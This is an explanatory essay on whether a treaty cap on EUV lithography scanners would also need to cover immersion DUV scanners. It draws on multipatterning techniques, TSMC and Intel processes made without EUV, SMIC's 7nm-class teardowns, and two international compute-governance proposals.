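# Whether a cap on EUV lithography capacity must also cover immersion DUV scanners

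## What would a cap on EUV scanners count, and what would it miss?

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints the finest patterns on computer chips, using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm). Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the machines, and chipmakers rely on them for most of the processors that train and run AI models. An EUV capacity cap would be an agreed limit on the number or use of these machines, meant to hold down the output of leading-edge chips. It is so far only an idea. The closest measure in force is a Dutch ban on exporting EUV machines to China, which the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) dates to 2019.

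Anyone who drafts a cap on EUV scanners has to decide whether to include immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners, an older kind of machine that prints with 193 nm light through a film of water. Chipmakers own many more of these than EUV scanners. According to the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC made and sold 7nm chips in 2022 without EUV machines. It did so by printing the densest layers in several passes with immersion scanners.

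### How a scanner builds up a chip

A lithography scanner is essentially a projector. Light passes through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern, and the optics shrink the image and focus it on a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive layer called photoresist. The machine prints one copy, shifts the wafer slightly and prints the next, as ASML's *Lithography principles* describes. An exposure is one pass of a whole wafer through the scanner under one mask. Other machines then etch away or deposit material where the pattern allows. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, put lithography at about 30 percent of the cost of an advanced logic chip in a March 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

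All of these steps make one layer, and ASML says an entire chip requires repeating them 100 times or more. Each new layer must line up with the one beneath it, and engineers call the accuracy of this alignment overlay. On the best machines, the error is little more than a nanometre. If a wire misses the contact it should meet, the chip may fail.

A factory's capacity is the number of wafers it can begin to process, usually per month ("wafer starts"). Its output of working chips is its wafer starts, times the number of chips that fit on a wafer, times the yield, which is the share of those chips that work. A cap on scanners directly limits only wafer starts, so a chipmaker could still raise its output by improving yield or designing smaller chips.

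Only a minority of a chip's layers need EUV, and DUV machines print the rest. Patel counts about 70 masks for a 3nm wafer, about 20 of them EUV. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's AI chips, uses up to 14 EUV layers in its 5nm process, according to AnandTech's *TSMC Roadmap Update*. SemiAnalysis put the number at about 25 for the first version of TSMC's 3nm process.

Those DUV machines are of two types, immersion scanners and simpler "dry" scanners, which have no water between lens and wafer. Sources disagree about which type patterns more layers. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* says immersion scanners pattern most layers on every advanced chip. Jeroen de Groot of ASML, interviewed in *The popularity of maturity* (Brunton, 2023), said dry machines pattern most layers even on advanced chips. De Groot markets dry machines, and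 neither source gives a layer count, so the question remains unresolved.

A factory with EUV scanners also needs DUV scanners, but an inspector who found an immersion scanner would learn little about what the factory makes. ASML sells the *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi*, an immersion model, for the "mid-critical" layers just above the transistors in both advanced and mature chips.

### The resolution limit

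What separates the machines is the smallest feature each can print in one exposure. A single formula, the Rayleigh criterion, governs it:

CD = k1 × λ / NA

ASML gives the smallest feature a lithography machine can print as *CD = k1 • λ / NA*, where CD is the critical dimension, λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA is the numerical aperture, a measure of how much light the optics can collect. The coefficient k1 covers all other process factors and physically cannot go below 0.25. In a pattern of evenly spaced lines, CD is the half-pitch, which is half the distance from one line to the next (the pitch).

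An immersion scanner has a wavelength of 193 nm and an aperture of 1.35, so its resolution limit is 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nm, which is a pitch of roughly 72 nm. Production machines come close to this limit. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2050i* has a rated resolution of 38 or 40 nm, depending on how it shapes its light. That gives a pitch of 76 or 80 nm and a k1 of about 0.27 or 0.28, so lowering k1 to its minimum of 0.25 would improve resolution very little.

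An EUV scanner has a much smaller aperture, 0.33, but its wavelength is fourteen times shorter. Its theoretical limit is about 10 nm, and ASML's *EUV lithography systems* gives a working figure of 13 nm. The newest EUV models, called High-NA, raise the aperture to 0.55 and print at 8 nm. The table also includes a dry scanner with a 193 nm light source, for which ASML's *DUV lithography systems* lists a resolution of 65 nm.

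| Machine | Wavelength | NA | Half-pitch at k1 = 0.25 | Rated resolution | Pitch at that rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry DUV (193 nm) | 193 nm | 0.93 | 52 nm | 65 nm | 130 nm |
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 36 nm | 38–40 nm | 76–80 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 10 nm | 13 nm | 26 nm |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 6 nm | 8 nm | 16 nm |

A "node" name such as 7nm labels a generation of manufacturing process and doesn't measure any feature on the chip. SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions*, an early 2023 analysis of export rules, lists the tightest metal pitch in several TSMC processes as 64 nm at the 16nm and 12nm nodes, 40 nm at 7nm, and 28 nm at 5nm. All of these are finer than the 76 nm an immersion scanner can manage in one exposure. An ordinary EUV scanner can only just reach 28 nm.

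The formula limits the resolution of one exposure, but it doesn't limit how many exposures a chipmaker can use on a layer. Multipatterning, which builds one dense layer from several exposures or from added deposition and etching steps, takes an immersion scanner well below 76 nm. A cap on EUV scanners would be enough, and even stricter than necessary, if the formula alone determined what a scanner could print. A rule based on single-exposure resolution will cover only EUV scanners. SemiAnalysis concluded that regulators should decide which pitch to block, then restrict every machine that can reach it by any economical method.

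### Why EUV scanners attract a cap

EUV scanners are few, expensive and hard to acquire secretly. ASML shipped 48 of them in 2025, compared with 131 immersion scanners, according to Tom's Hardware, which puts the price at roughly $180 million for a current standard model and about $380 million for a High-NA model. A High-NA machine arrives in 250 crates and takes 250 engineers six months to assemble. Patel estimated that chipmakers have only 250 to 300 EUV scanners in place. ASML sold all of them, so its sales records would provide most of the information needed for a register.

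A few EUV scanners can also make the chips for a large amount of computing. Patel calculated how many scanners are needed for a data centre with a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips. It needs about 55,000 wafers at 3nm, each with 20 EUV exposures, or 1.1 million exposures in all. The 5nm wafers and the memory chips bring the total to about 2 million. A scanner that exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time completes roughly 590,000 exposures a year. The gigawatt therefore needs about three and a half scanners running for a year. Those scanners cost $1.2 billion, while the data centre costs about $50 billion.

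The weak point in that calculation is the assumed speed of 75 wafers an hour. Tom's Hardware gives a rated speed of at least 160 for an EUV model already in wide use, which would lower the answer to about 1.6 scanners per gigawatt. Rated speeds overstate what a machine does in practice, so the true number is probably between the two. The difference hardly matters to a regulator, because a treaty body could count a handful of scanners per gigawatt but could not count the chips themselves.

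ASML may not remain the only supplier of EUV scanners. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had developed a prototype EUV machine, according to the encyclopedia article *Extreme ultraviolet lithography*. A prototype is a long way from volume production, but a cap would have to apply to any maker of EUV scanners, so rationing ASML's deliveries would not be enough.

### Slowing AI compute, or stopping it

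How much the immersion route matters depends on what the cap is for. One possible aim is to slow the growth of AI compute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes production quotas on high-performance AI chips to pace AI progress and give regulators time to put safety evaluations in place. The quotas are part of its plan for a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would let governments halt very large training runs.

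The other aim is to stop the production of new AI chips altogether. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) discusses this as a fallback. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards AI far beyond human ability as a threat to human survival. Its draft treaty would let chip production continue under monitoring, with optional annual limits to keep any country from building up enough capacity to break out of the agreement quickly. If monitoring production and preventing smuggling proved infeasible, governments could ban all new AI chips instead.

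How much a leak matters depends on the policy's aim. Suppose, for illustration, that a cap holds the output of EUV-made AI chips at 100 units a year, while factories without EUV make 2 units. If the aim is a slowdown, those 2 units are negligible at first. But if the uncapped output doubled every year and the capped output stayed flat, the uncapped output would reach 32 units in the fifth year, nearly a quarter of the total. A slowdown policy could therefore leave immersion scanners uncapped for a while, but how long depends on how fast their output grows.

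If the capped output is zero, the same 2 units become the world's entire supply of new AI chips, and all of it belongs to whoever owns the immersion scanners. Other governments seem unlikely to shut down their own factories on those terms. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger from existing chips depends on the absolute number that are unmonitored, regardless of their share of the total. The same reasoning applies to new chips, so a ban on production leaves very little room for exceptions.

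### What two proposals would count

*You can't address AI's risks by banning ASML's exports* (Van Gerven, 2026) describes a plan by Kritika Maheshwari and Otto Barten to govern AI by restricting who may buy ASML's most advanced scanners, rather than by capping their number. The plan's main target is Elon Musk's planned chip venture. Van Gerven shares Maheshwari and Barten's worries about AI but thinks only international agreements can deal with them. The pause-button plan and the draft treaty are both designs for such agreements, and they differ on which equipment to count.

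Al Ramiah and colleagues want an international body to keep a three-tier register of critical equipment and components. The top tier lists EUV and High-NA EUV systems, chip-design software, ion implantation and annealing equipment, inspection tools, and "key optics and laser systems" such as Zeiss lenses and Cymer lasers. The lower tiers include EUV masks, specialty gases and photoresists, and the equipment for advanced packaging and for high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in most AI chips. No tier lists DUV scanners. The register is explicitly open to additions, and the entry for optics and lasers might cover some parts of a new immersion scanner, but that entry would not count the scanners that chipmakers already own.

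Their production quota is broader than their register because it applies to any chip above a performance threshold. An AI chip made on immersion scanners would count against the quota if the maker declared it. The register is meant to expose makers who do not declare their chips, but it omits DUV scanners, which leaves a gap for undeclared chips made on them.

Scher and colleagues propose much broader coverage. Article II of their agreement defines AI chip manufacturing equipment as whatever factories use to fabricate, test, assemble or package AI chips, and it lists lithography without separating EUV from DUV. Another definition treats every chip at the 28nm node or better as "advanced", which includes chips made with processes far older than EUV. Under Article VI, countries inside the agreement could transfer AI chip manufacturing equipment to one another only with the consensus of its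 Executive Council, whose initial members would be the United States and China. In their commentary, they suggest starting more narrowly, by monitoring the production of memory and logic chips, the later assembly steps, and key inputs "such as EUV lithography machines".

Both documents set numerical limits on chips rather than scanners, and use equipment controls to help enforce those limits. An EUV capacity cap would use the scanner count as both the limit and the means of enforcing it. This is simpler to verify, but leaves no chip quota to limit production that the scanner count misses.

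The draft treaty's broad definition has its own problem, because coverage depends on how equipment is used. It covers an immersion scanner that prints AI chips but treats the same model as ordinary equipment in a factory that makes phone chips, and Article VI leaves transfers of ordinary equipment between member countries unrestricted. China would be a founding member, so a Chinese chipmaker could keep buying immersion scanners for phone chips and later use them to make AI chips. The draft partly addresses this by also calling for monitoring of facilities "potentially producing" AI chips, but nobody has yet written the annex that would specify which factories that phrase covers.

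## How can an immersion scanner print features finer than its own limit?

A single immersion exposure can print a pitch of 76 nm, but the wires of a 7nm chip have a pitch of 40 nm. To reach the finer pitch, chipmakers can split a layer into several exposures, each with a coarser pattern, or print coarse lines once and multiply them with deposition and etching machines. Most fine layers need some of both, because cutting the multiplied lines into wires takes more exposures.

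### Splitting a layer between masks

Litho-etch-litho-etch (LELE) divides a dense pattern between two masks. The chipmaker prints and etches every other line, coats the wafer with fresh photoresist, then prints and etches the remaining lines in the gaps. Two exposures with an 80 nm pitch give a finished pitch of 40 nm. Electronic Design's *A Look Behind the Mask of Multi-Patterning* calls LELE the most common form of double patterning at the 20 nm node. Chipmakers can also use three or four rounds of printing and etching.

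The weakness of LELE is overlay, the alignment of the second exposure with the first. If lines and gaps are both meant to be 20 nm wide and the second exposure lands 3 nm too far to the right, the gaps alternate between 23 nm and 17 nm across the whole layer. Cadence, which sells chip-design software, estimates that designers must give up about 10 nm to allow for such errors, so a method that should reach 40 nm reaches only 50 nm.

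Some patterns also cannot be split between just two masks. This usually happens with vias, the small vertical connections between one wiring layer and the next. *DSA-aware multiple patterning for the manufacturing of vias* (2019) treats assigning vias to masks as graph colouring. Each via is a point, a link joins any two that are too close to print together, and each mask is a colour, so linked points must have different colours. Three vias that are all too close to one another therefore need three masks.

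### Multiplying lines from a single exposure

Self-aligned double patterning (SADP) removes the second exposure. Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) is the same process done twice. Pflüger, Kline and colleagues (2019), in *Extracting Dimensional Parameters of Gratings Produced with Self-Aligned Multiple Patterning Using GISAXS*, describe a test wafer that went from a 128 nm pitch to 32 nm this way:

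1. The scanner prints lines with a 128 nm pitch, and an etch fixes them in the material below. These lines are temporary.
2. A deposition machine coats the lines with an even film, which covers their tops, their sides and the floor of the trenches between them.
3. An etch that works straight downwards strips the film from the tops and the floors. The film on the sides survives.
4. A chemical etch dissolves the original lines and leaves the side coatings, called spacers, standing alone. Every line had two sides, so there are now twice as many lines, and the pitch is 64 nm.
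5. The spacers serve as the starting lines for another round of steps 2 to 4, which brings the pitch to 32 nm.

The scanner is used only for the first step, and an immersion machine can easily print a 128 nm pitch. The thickness of the film sets the final spacing, and deposition machines control that thickness very precisely. Starting from 76 nm, the finest pitch an immersion scanner can print, one round gives 38 nm and two rounds give 19 nm.

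Older, dry scanners can also use multiple patterning to print finer features. SemiAnalysis calculated that a dry scanner with SAQP could reach the 40 nm pitch of TSMC's 7nm process, since it would only have to print lines 160 nm apart. A cap that covered immersion scanners but not dry ones would therefore not fully prevent chipmakers from reaching this pitch, although they would have difficulty making the subsequent cuts with a dry scanner.

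### Cutting the lines into wires

Spacers produce long parallel lines with no ends, but a circuit needs short wires of different lengths. Another mask therefore defines where each line should break. Engineers call it a cut mask if it removes pieces of the lines, or a block mask if it shields spots from the etch that digs the wires' trenches.

imec, a Belgian chip research centre, built a 32 nm metal layer in this way and measured how much room for error the blocks had. Each block is a plug across one trench, and the plug's width becomes the gap between two wire ends, which imec wanted to be 21 nm. The plug also has to be the right length. If it is too short, the wire stays connected, and if it is too long, it pinches the wire next door. Ideally it ends halfway across the 16 nm spacer on either side, which leaves a tolerance of 8 nm. imec found a local variation of about 6 nm (at three standard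 deviations), and that was with an EUV scanner printing the blocks.

Self-aligned cutting makes this easier. The chipmaker makes neighbouring lines from different materials and uses an etch that removes only one of them, so a cut that spills onto the next line does no harm. Each material needs its own cut mask. In *Application-Specific Lithography*, the lithography writer Fred Chen (2024) works through an example with a 38 nm pitch. Each mask cuts every other line, and those lines are 76 nm apart, which one immersion exposure can just print. The process takes three exposures, one for the lines and two for the cuts, or four if the lines are printed by a form of LELE.

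Below a 38 nm pitch, the lines need a second round of spacers, and alternate lines are too close together to cut in a single exposure. imec's all-immersion design for a 32 nm pitch uses three block masks. *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*, a 2026 newsletter article by chentfred, counts up to four cut or block masks for a 24 nm pitch.

| Metal pitch | How the layer is made | Immersion exposures | EUV exposures |
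|---|---|---|---|
| 38 nm | SADP and two self-aligned cuts | 3 | 0 |
| 38 nm | LELE and two self-aligned cuts | 4 | 0 |
| 32 nm | SAQP and three block masks | 4 | 0 |
| 32 nm | SAQP and one EUV block mask | 1 | 1 |
| 32 nm | Lines and gaps in one EUV exposure | 0 | 1 |
| 24 nm | SAQP and up to four cut or block masks | up to 5 | 0 |

The single EUV exposure in the table is a best case. According to an article on SemiWiki, an industry website, a standard EUV scanner can't print gaps between line ends narrower than about 25 nm. The article recommends a separate exposure for the cuts. A pitch of about 40 nm then takes three exposures with immersion, compared with two with EUV, and a pitch of 32 nm takes four with immersion, compared with one or two with EUV.

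Most of the immersion exposures are used for the cuts, so the number of exposures depends partly on the chip's design. If designers leave wider gaps between wire ends, neighbouring cuts can merge into one larger shape that is easier to print. chentfred estimates in *A Subtle Design Rule Implementation Can Significantly Reduce Multipatterning* that gaps of only half a pitch would push a layer past four masks. A chipmaker short of immersion scanners could reduce the number of exposures by accepting a slightly larger chip.

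### What gets harder

The lines in SAQP come from one exposure and cannot be misaligned with each other, although SemiAnalysis described SAQP as four layers of lithography that must line up. Overlay matters once the lines are cut, and it matters more with every mask. SemiAnalysis gives an overlay of 1.5 nm for both ASML's 2022 immersion model and the main EUV model that ASML shipped in 2021, so the immersion scanner places each exposure about as accurately as the EUV scanner but has to do so more often. If two cut masks each miss the lines by up to 1.5 nm, independently, they miss each other by about 2.1 nm.

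The lines have a different problem, known as pitchwalk, in which the spacing alternates between too wide and too narrow. Suppose the 32 nm grating should have 16 nm lines and 16 nm gaps. With spacers 16 nm thick in both rounds, the printed lines must be 48 nm wide, with 80 nm trenches between them. The final gap where a printed line stood is the line's width minus two spacers, or 48 − 32 = 16 nm. The final gap in the middle of each trench is the trench's width minus four spacers, or 80 − 64 = 16 nm. If the scanner prints the lines 2 nm too wide, the gaps where lines stood grow to 18 nm and those in the middle of the trenches shrink to 14 nm, a difference of 4 nm. An error in the thickness of the first film also upsets the spacing.

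Pflüger and colleagues cite earlier work in which slightly uneven spacing, or pitchwalk, led to large variations in etch depth between transistor fins, the thin upright ridges of silicon that carry the current. Pitchwalk can also reduce a chip's speed and power efficiency, according to Applied Materials' *Advanced Patterning*.

A factory must measure pitchwalk before correcting it. Pflüger and colleagues tested an X-ray method on gratings with deliberately uneven spacing. They took 26 measurements of each grating at a Berlin synchrotron, about 100 minutes of X-ray exposure in all, and the pitchwalk values still had an uncertainty of 0.5 to 2 nm. Factories normally use faster optical methods, but every spacer round still adds a deposition, two etches and something more to measure.

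Designers also lose some freedom, because spacers come in even numbers and the wires between them therefore come in odd numbers. A common layout with four wires between two power rails doesn't fit. The workaround in the SemiWiki article is to merge some spacers by narrowing the space between certain starting lines, but this breaks the pattern's symmetry and makes pitchwalk more likely. The scanner's focus then has to stay within a tighter range, and an error of even 30 nm could be too much.

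Bends are harder still, because spacer methods naturally produce straight parallel lines. In 2024, SMIC applied for a patent on a method that deals with these restrictions by dividing the chip into zones. Some zones have dense SAQP lines, and others have looser LELE patterns that can take more varied shapes. Chentfred, who analysed the application, expects the looser zones to reduce the chip's overall density.

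### Two processes that did without EUV

TSMC's first 7nm process used no EUV. It went into volume production in the second quarter of 2018, according to TSMC's *An Innovation Pioneer*. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC 7nm HD and HP Cells, 2nd Gen 7nm* lists how TSMC patterned 15 of its layers. Only the fins, at a 30 nm pitch, needed self-aligned quadruple patterning. The transistor gates and the five finest metal layers used self-aligned double patterning, and the other eight layers needed one exposure each. TSMC stopped shrinking the metal pitch at 40 nm to stay within double patterning. It later used EUV on four layers of a version called N7+, according to AnandTech's *TSMC*.

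Intel chose a finer pitch for its 10nm process, which despite the name is comparable to TSMC's 7nm. In *10 nm technology leadership* (2017), Intel vice-president Kaizad Mistry announced a minimum metal pitch of 36 nm, made with self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP), and said manufacturing would begin in the second half of that year. Intel had originally planned to ship in 2016. In April 2018 it delayed volume production again, to 2019, because too few chips worked. Chief executive Brian Krzanich blamed multipatterning, with up to six exposures for some features (Shilov, 2018, *Intel Delays Mass Production of 10 nm CPUs to 2019*).

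Intel's difficulties only partly support the conclusion that immersion stops being practical for metal at a 38 nm pitch, because the company changed several other things at the same time, including where it placed the contacts on its transistors. TSMC had also managed SAQP at an even finer pitch in its fins. Fins are a regular pattern, but metal layers need many irregular cuts, so the cuts are a more likely cause of Intel's difficulties than the spacers. Intel eventually got the process to work without EUV.

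### Is 5nm within reach?

On resolution alone, a cap on EUV capacity must also cover immersion scanners. Jones (2022), in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, puts the limit of immersion self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) at 20 nm, fine enough for any 3nm process. SemiAnalysis calculated that the 28 nm pitch of TSMC's 5nm process would need a k1 of 0.391, well above the physical minimum of 0.25.

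TSMC itself considered using DUV at 5nm. At the International Electron Devices Meeting in 2019, it showed two layouts for a 5nm standard cell, the basic building block of a chip. The EUV layout had room for six wiring tracks and the DUV layout had room for 5.5. TSMC did not publish the pitches, but Chen calculated them from the cell height later measured in an Apple chip, which was 210 nm. Six tracks in that height give a pitch of 35 nm, and 5.5 tracks give 38 nm, the limit of double patterning. (SemiAnalysis' 28 nm may refer to a different metal layer.) A layout on a slide is much weaker evidence than a product, and the 5nm process that TSMC sells relies on EUV. But the layout suggests that even a chipmaker with EUV scanners could move some layers back to immersion if a cap left it with too few EUV scanners.

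At tighter pitches, the objections to immersion are mostly about cost. imec (2017) called SAQP with three immersion blocks "cost-prohibitive and complex" for a 32 nm metal layer, but its own figures show that printing the blocks with EUV lowers wafer cost by only 20 percent. imec was also developing its EUV process with ASML. Semiconductor Engineering's *Multi-Patterning EUV Vs. High-NA EUV*, written before 3nm production began, likewise described immersion as too unwieldy and expensive at 5nm.

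Others expected China to go ahead despite these difficulties. Burn Lin, a former TSMC vice-president, thought SMIC should be able to reach 5nm with machines it already had, the South China Morning Post reported. According to Asia Times, he added that this would require fourfold patterning, which would be very expensive and might result in low yield. SemiAnalysis thought a state could afford the extra cost. A group in Shanghai has produced a paper design for 5nm with a metal pitch of about 30 nm. Chen reports in *CSTIC 2023* that some layers need up to six masks and that the line cuts worry the group most. Chen put the total at roughly 80 masks for the multipatterned layers alone, more than the 70 or so that Patel counts for an entire 3nm wafer made with EUV.

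These engineers disagree more about what counts as possible than about the physics. A company that competes with TSMC on price could not sell chips made this way, but a government that wants AI chips at any price might pay for them. SMIC has since settled part of the question. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, took apart its newest phone chip and found a metal layer with a pitch of 32.5 nm. The next two metal layers have pitches of 38 and 40 nm, where double patterning is enough, so no one has yet demonstrated a full 5nm process made this way.

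Fewer people expect the route to continue to 3nm. Chen wrote in 2024 that 5nm was clearly as far as Chinese companies could take it. Dan Hutcheson of the analysis firm TechInsights, quoted on SemiWiki, also thought SAQP might be enough for 5nm-class chips but that competing beyond them would require EUV. In its 2024 patent application, SMIC aims for a 24 nm pitch, which would be in the 3nm range, but companies patent many processes that they never manage to run.

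### EUV runs into the same problem

A standard EUV scanner is rated to print a 26 nm pitch, but Semiconductor Engineering expected single exposures to stop being practical at around 28 to 30 nm. Part of the reason is that each EUV photon has about fourteen times the energy of a photon from an immersion scanner, so the same dose contains only about a fourteenth as many photons. With so few photons, random variation affects where some edges fall. The photons also knock electrons loose in the photoresist, which travel a few nanometres and blur the pattern.

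Chen believes the blur makes the effective limit 40 to 50 nm for a typical photoresist. TSMC's success with EUV at 5nm suggests the limit is lower, unless TSMC splits its finest layers between masks. James reports in *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details* that TSMC's first 3nm process did need EUV multipatterning, and that a cheaper version called N3E went back to single exposures on some layers and lost some density as a result.

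A layer that needs two EUV exposures takes about twice as much scanner time, so the scanners allowed under an EUV cap could make fewer wafers of the most advanced chips. High-NA scanners could print many of those layers in one exposure, and TSMC (2026) plans to use them in volume production from 2030. A cap that counted each of them as one ordinary EUV scanner would then allow more output than its drafters intended.

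## What has SMIC made without EUV?

SMIC has sold three generations of 7nm-class chips, all made without EUV scanners. It calls the processes N+1, N+2 and N+3, counting up from its older 14nm process, and has published very little about them. Most of what outsiders know comes from firms that buy the finished products and cut the chips open.

### From a Bitcoin miner to a phone

The first of these chips turned up in 2022, in a machine for mining Bitcoin. TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* calls it the most advanced SMIC product the firm had seen. By then the chip was about a year old. Its designer, MinerVa, dated the start of production to July 2021, according to SemiAnalysis' *China's SMIC Is Shipping 7nm Foundry ASICs*. A regulator who relied on teardowns would have learned of the process a year late. (SemiAnalysis called the process N+2 at the time, but TechInsights'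 *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment* lists it as N+1, and SemiAnalysis has since adopted that name.)

A Bitcoin miner is an easy first product. The chip measured only 19.3 mm², so a defect spoiled very little of the wafer, and each machine used 360 chips. TechInsights thought the chip might be a step towards a true 7nm process, with dense memory cells as well as dense logic.

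Engineers disagreed over whether to call SMIC's process 7nm. Jones pointed out that SMIC had spaced its transistor fins more widely than TSMC did at 10nm, and had only matched TSMC's 10nm spacing for the gates and the second metal layer. But SMIC fitted 89 million transistors into a square millimetre, about as many as TSMC and Samsung did in their first 7nm processes. It did this by using a shorter standard cell, with six wiring tracks instead of the 8.25 in TSMC's 10nm cell. Jones called the process "7nm class" and expected SMIC to reach a second-generation 7nm process in 2023 by tightening the spacing.

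Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a new processor called the Kirin 9000S, in August 2023, so Jones was right about the date. TechInsights traced the chip to SMIC from identifying features on the silicon. Its measurements showed that the process, N+2, had finer gates, fins and lower wires than SMIC's 14nm process, but coarser ones than any 5nm process TechInsights had seen. The chip measured 107 mm², more than five times the size of the mining chip. James notes in *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card* that the Kirin did the work of a flagship phone processor and included a 5G modem.

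Comparing the Kirin 9000S with a 2022 Qualcomm phone chip nearly isolates the quality of SMIC's process, because both chips contain the same small processor core, designed by Arm. Samsung made the Qualcomm chip on a more advanced process, but *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, 2023) found that the two versions of the core were about equal in speed and power use. It attributed this partly to Samsung's poor yield, so the comparison somewhat overstates the quality of SMIC's process.

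SMIC then stayed on N+2 for two years. TechInsights' *Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology* (2025) identified the same process in a laptop that Huawei launched in May 2025, which had been rumoured to have a 5nm chip. N+3 appeared late that year in the Kirin 9030, which powers Huawei's Mate 80 phones. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) reports that N+3 achieves a real gain in density but remains well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5nm processes.

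### Inside the Kirin 9030

The fullest public account of N+3 is the teardown that Ahmad and Wagner published in June 2026. They cut thin slices through a few spots in the chip's logic and memory and photographed them with a transmission electron microscope. They cut in two directions because the lines in each metal layer run at right angles to those in the next. For comparison, they did the same to the Helio G99, a cheap phone chip that MediaTek designed and TSMC made on N6, a 7nm-class process that uses some EUV.

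The table lists Ahmad and Wagner's main measurements beside the nominal N6 pitches they use for comparison. Most of the N+2 values are calculated from the percentage changes they report, and the N+2 density is estimated from cell size.

| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Height of a standard cell | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Metal 0 pitch (wires inside a cell) | 40 nm | 32.5 nm | 40 nm |
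| Metal 1 pitch | 42 nm | 38 nm | 57 nm |
| Metal 2 pitch | 42 nm | 40 nm | 40 nm |
| Metal 3 pitch | 44 nm | 44 nm | 40 nm |
| Transistors per mm² | about 93 million | 113.4 million | 107.7 million |

On these figures, double patterning could produce all of N+2's metal layers. N+3 is the first SMIC process with a metal layer that needs self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP). The fins need it too. Ahmad and Wagner worked out that SMIC prints lines 128 nm apart and divides that spacing by four. From metal 4 upwards, the pitch is at least 80 nm, which is about the finest an immersion scanner can print in one exposure. SMIC has confined the difficult patterning to a few layers at the bottom of the chip.

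Measurements from a handful of slices can be misleading. Ahmad and Wagner measured the metal 2 pitch on the TSMC chip at about 43 nm, but they believe it is really 40 nm and suspect that they cut through a sparsely wired spot. Differences of a nanometre or two between the columns therefore mean little. The 32.5 nm figure is more reliable because the widths of those wires also vary in the pattern expected from SAQP.

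Ahmad and Wagner say they can tell double from quadruple patterning under the microscope, but not DUV from EUV. SMIC is believed to have used no EUV because of the export ban, and because it used SAQP for a 32.5 nm pitch, which a company with an EUV scanner would have little reason to do.

### How much of the density came from lithography?

N+3 is about 5 percent denser than N6, on a standard measure that averages the areas of two common cells. The two processes have the same gate pitch, so the difference comes entirely from cell height. The ratio of their cell heights (240/228) and the ratio of their densities (113.4/107.7) are both 1.053.

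In N+3, SMIC made the cell shorter partly by placing each gate's electrical contact directly on top of the working part of the transistor, rather than off to one side as in N6. Both companies also save space by building each transistor from two fins, where the first chips with fins used three or four, and by leaving one gate's width between neighbouring cells, where older designs left two. Engineers call this kind of saving design-technology co-optimisation. But two fins carry less current than three, and closely packed cells disturb one another electrically. SMIC recovers some of the current with taller fins, about 9.5 times as high as they are wide, compared with 7.8 times in N6.

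The 32.5 nm wire pitch on N+3 raised density less than it could have, because SMIC used much of the finer pitch to fit an extra wire in each cell. N+3 has five wires between the power rails of each cell, while N+2 and N6 have four. The fifth wire makes the cell easier to connect, but Ahmad and Wagner estimate that going back to four would shorten the cell by about 15 percent. Intel's newest process, 18A, has shipped only with a looser pitch of 36 nm on the same layer, yet N+3 is 38 percent less dense than the densest version of 18A.

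Much of the progress from N+2 to N+3 also came from work unrelated to scanners. Gate pitch and cell height each fell by 9.5 percent, which together made the cells about 18 percent smaller. Double patterning can easily print the gate pitches of both nodes, so resolution was not the limit. Jones attributed the wide gate spacing of N+1 to the difficulty of making good contacts and insulating layers in a narrow space. SMIC has evidently improved at both, and a cap on scanners would not stop such gains.

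SMIC has also caught up in memory density. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that N+3's densest memory cell is slightly smaller than those of TSMC's N7 and N6, and that the Kirin 9030's main cache arrays take up 18 percent less area than its predecessor's. Part of this gain only made up for the unusually large memory cells in N+2.

The chip is much further behind in speed and power efficiency. Its fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's small, low-power cores does 20 percent more work on 1 watt. That gap reflects both design and manufacturing, because Apple's engineers are ahead of Huawei's and TSMC makes Apple's chips on newer processes. Even so, Ahmad and Wagner conclude that matching N6 in density leaves SMIC several generations behind the best chips on sale.

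A teardown cannot reveal yield, cost or volume. Laboratories take their chips from phones on sale, so they never examine the defective ones. Ahmad and Wagner judge N+3 to be less mature and more expensive than N6, but they have no factory figures and infer this from the extra patterning steps and from small flaws, such as metal 0 trenches that narrow towards the bottom. Analysts can reconstruct the number of masks from enough slices of the chip, and TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* documents the full set for paying subscribers. Anyone drafting a cap would want that number, because it determines how many wafers a given fleet of immersion scanners can finish.

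### What could follow N+3

SMIC has announced no successor to N+3, but Ahmad and Wagner sketch two. Their N+4 would drop the fifth wire, reducing the cell height to 198 nm, and tighten the gate pitch to 54 nm, which Intel achieved without EUV. These changes would give 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre, about the density of TSMC's 5nm process. The metal 2 pitch would have to shrink to about 35 nm, so another layer would need SAQP, and metal 1 might too. Ahmad and Wagner consider each change plausible but expect the combination to be harder than the step from N+2 to N+3.

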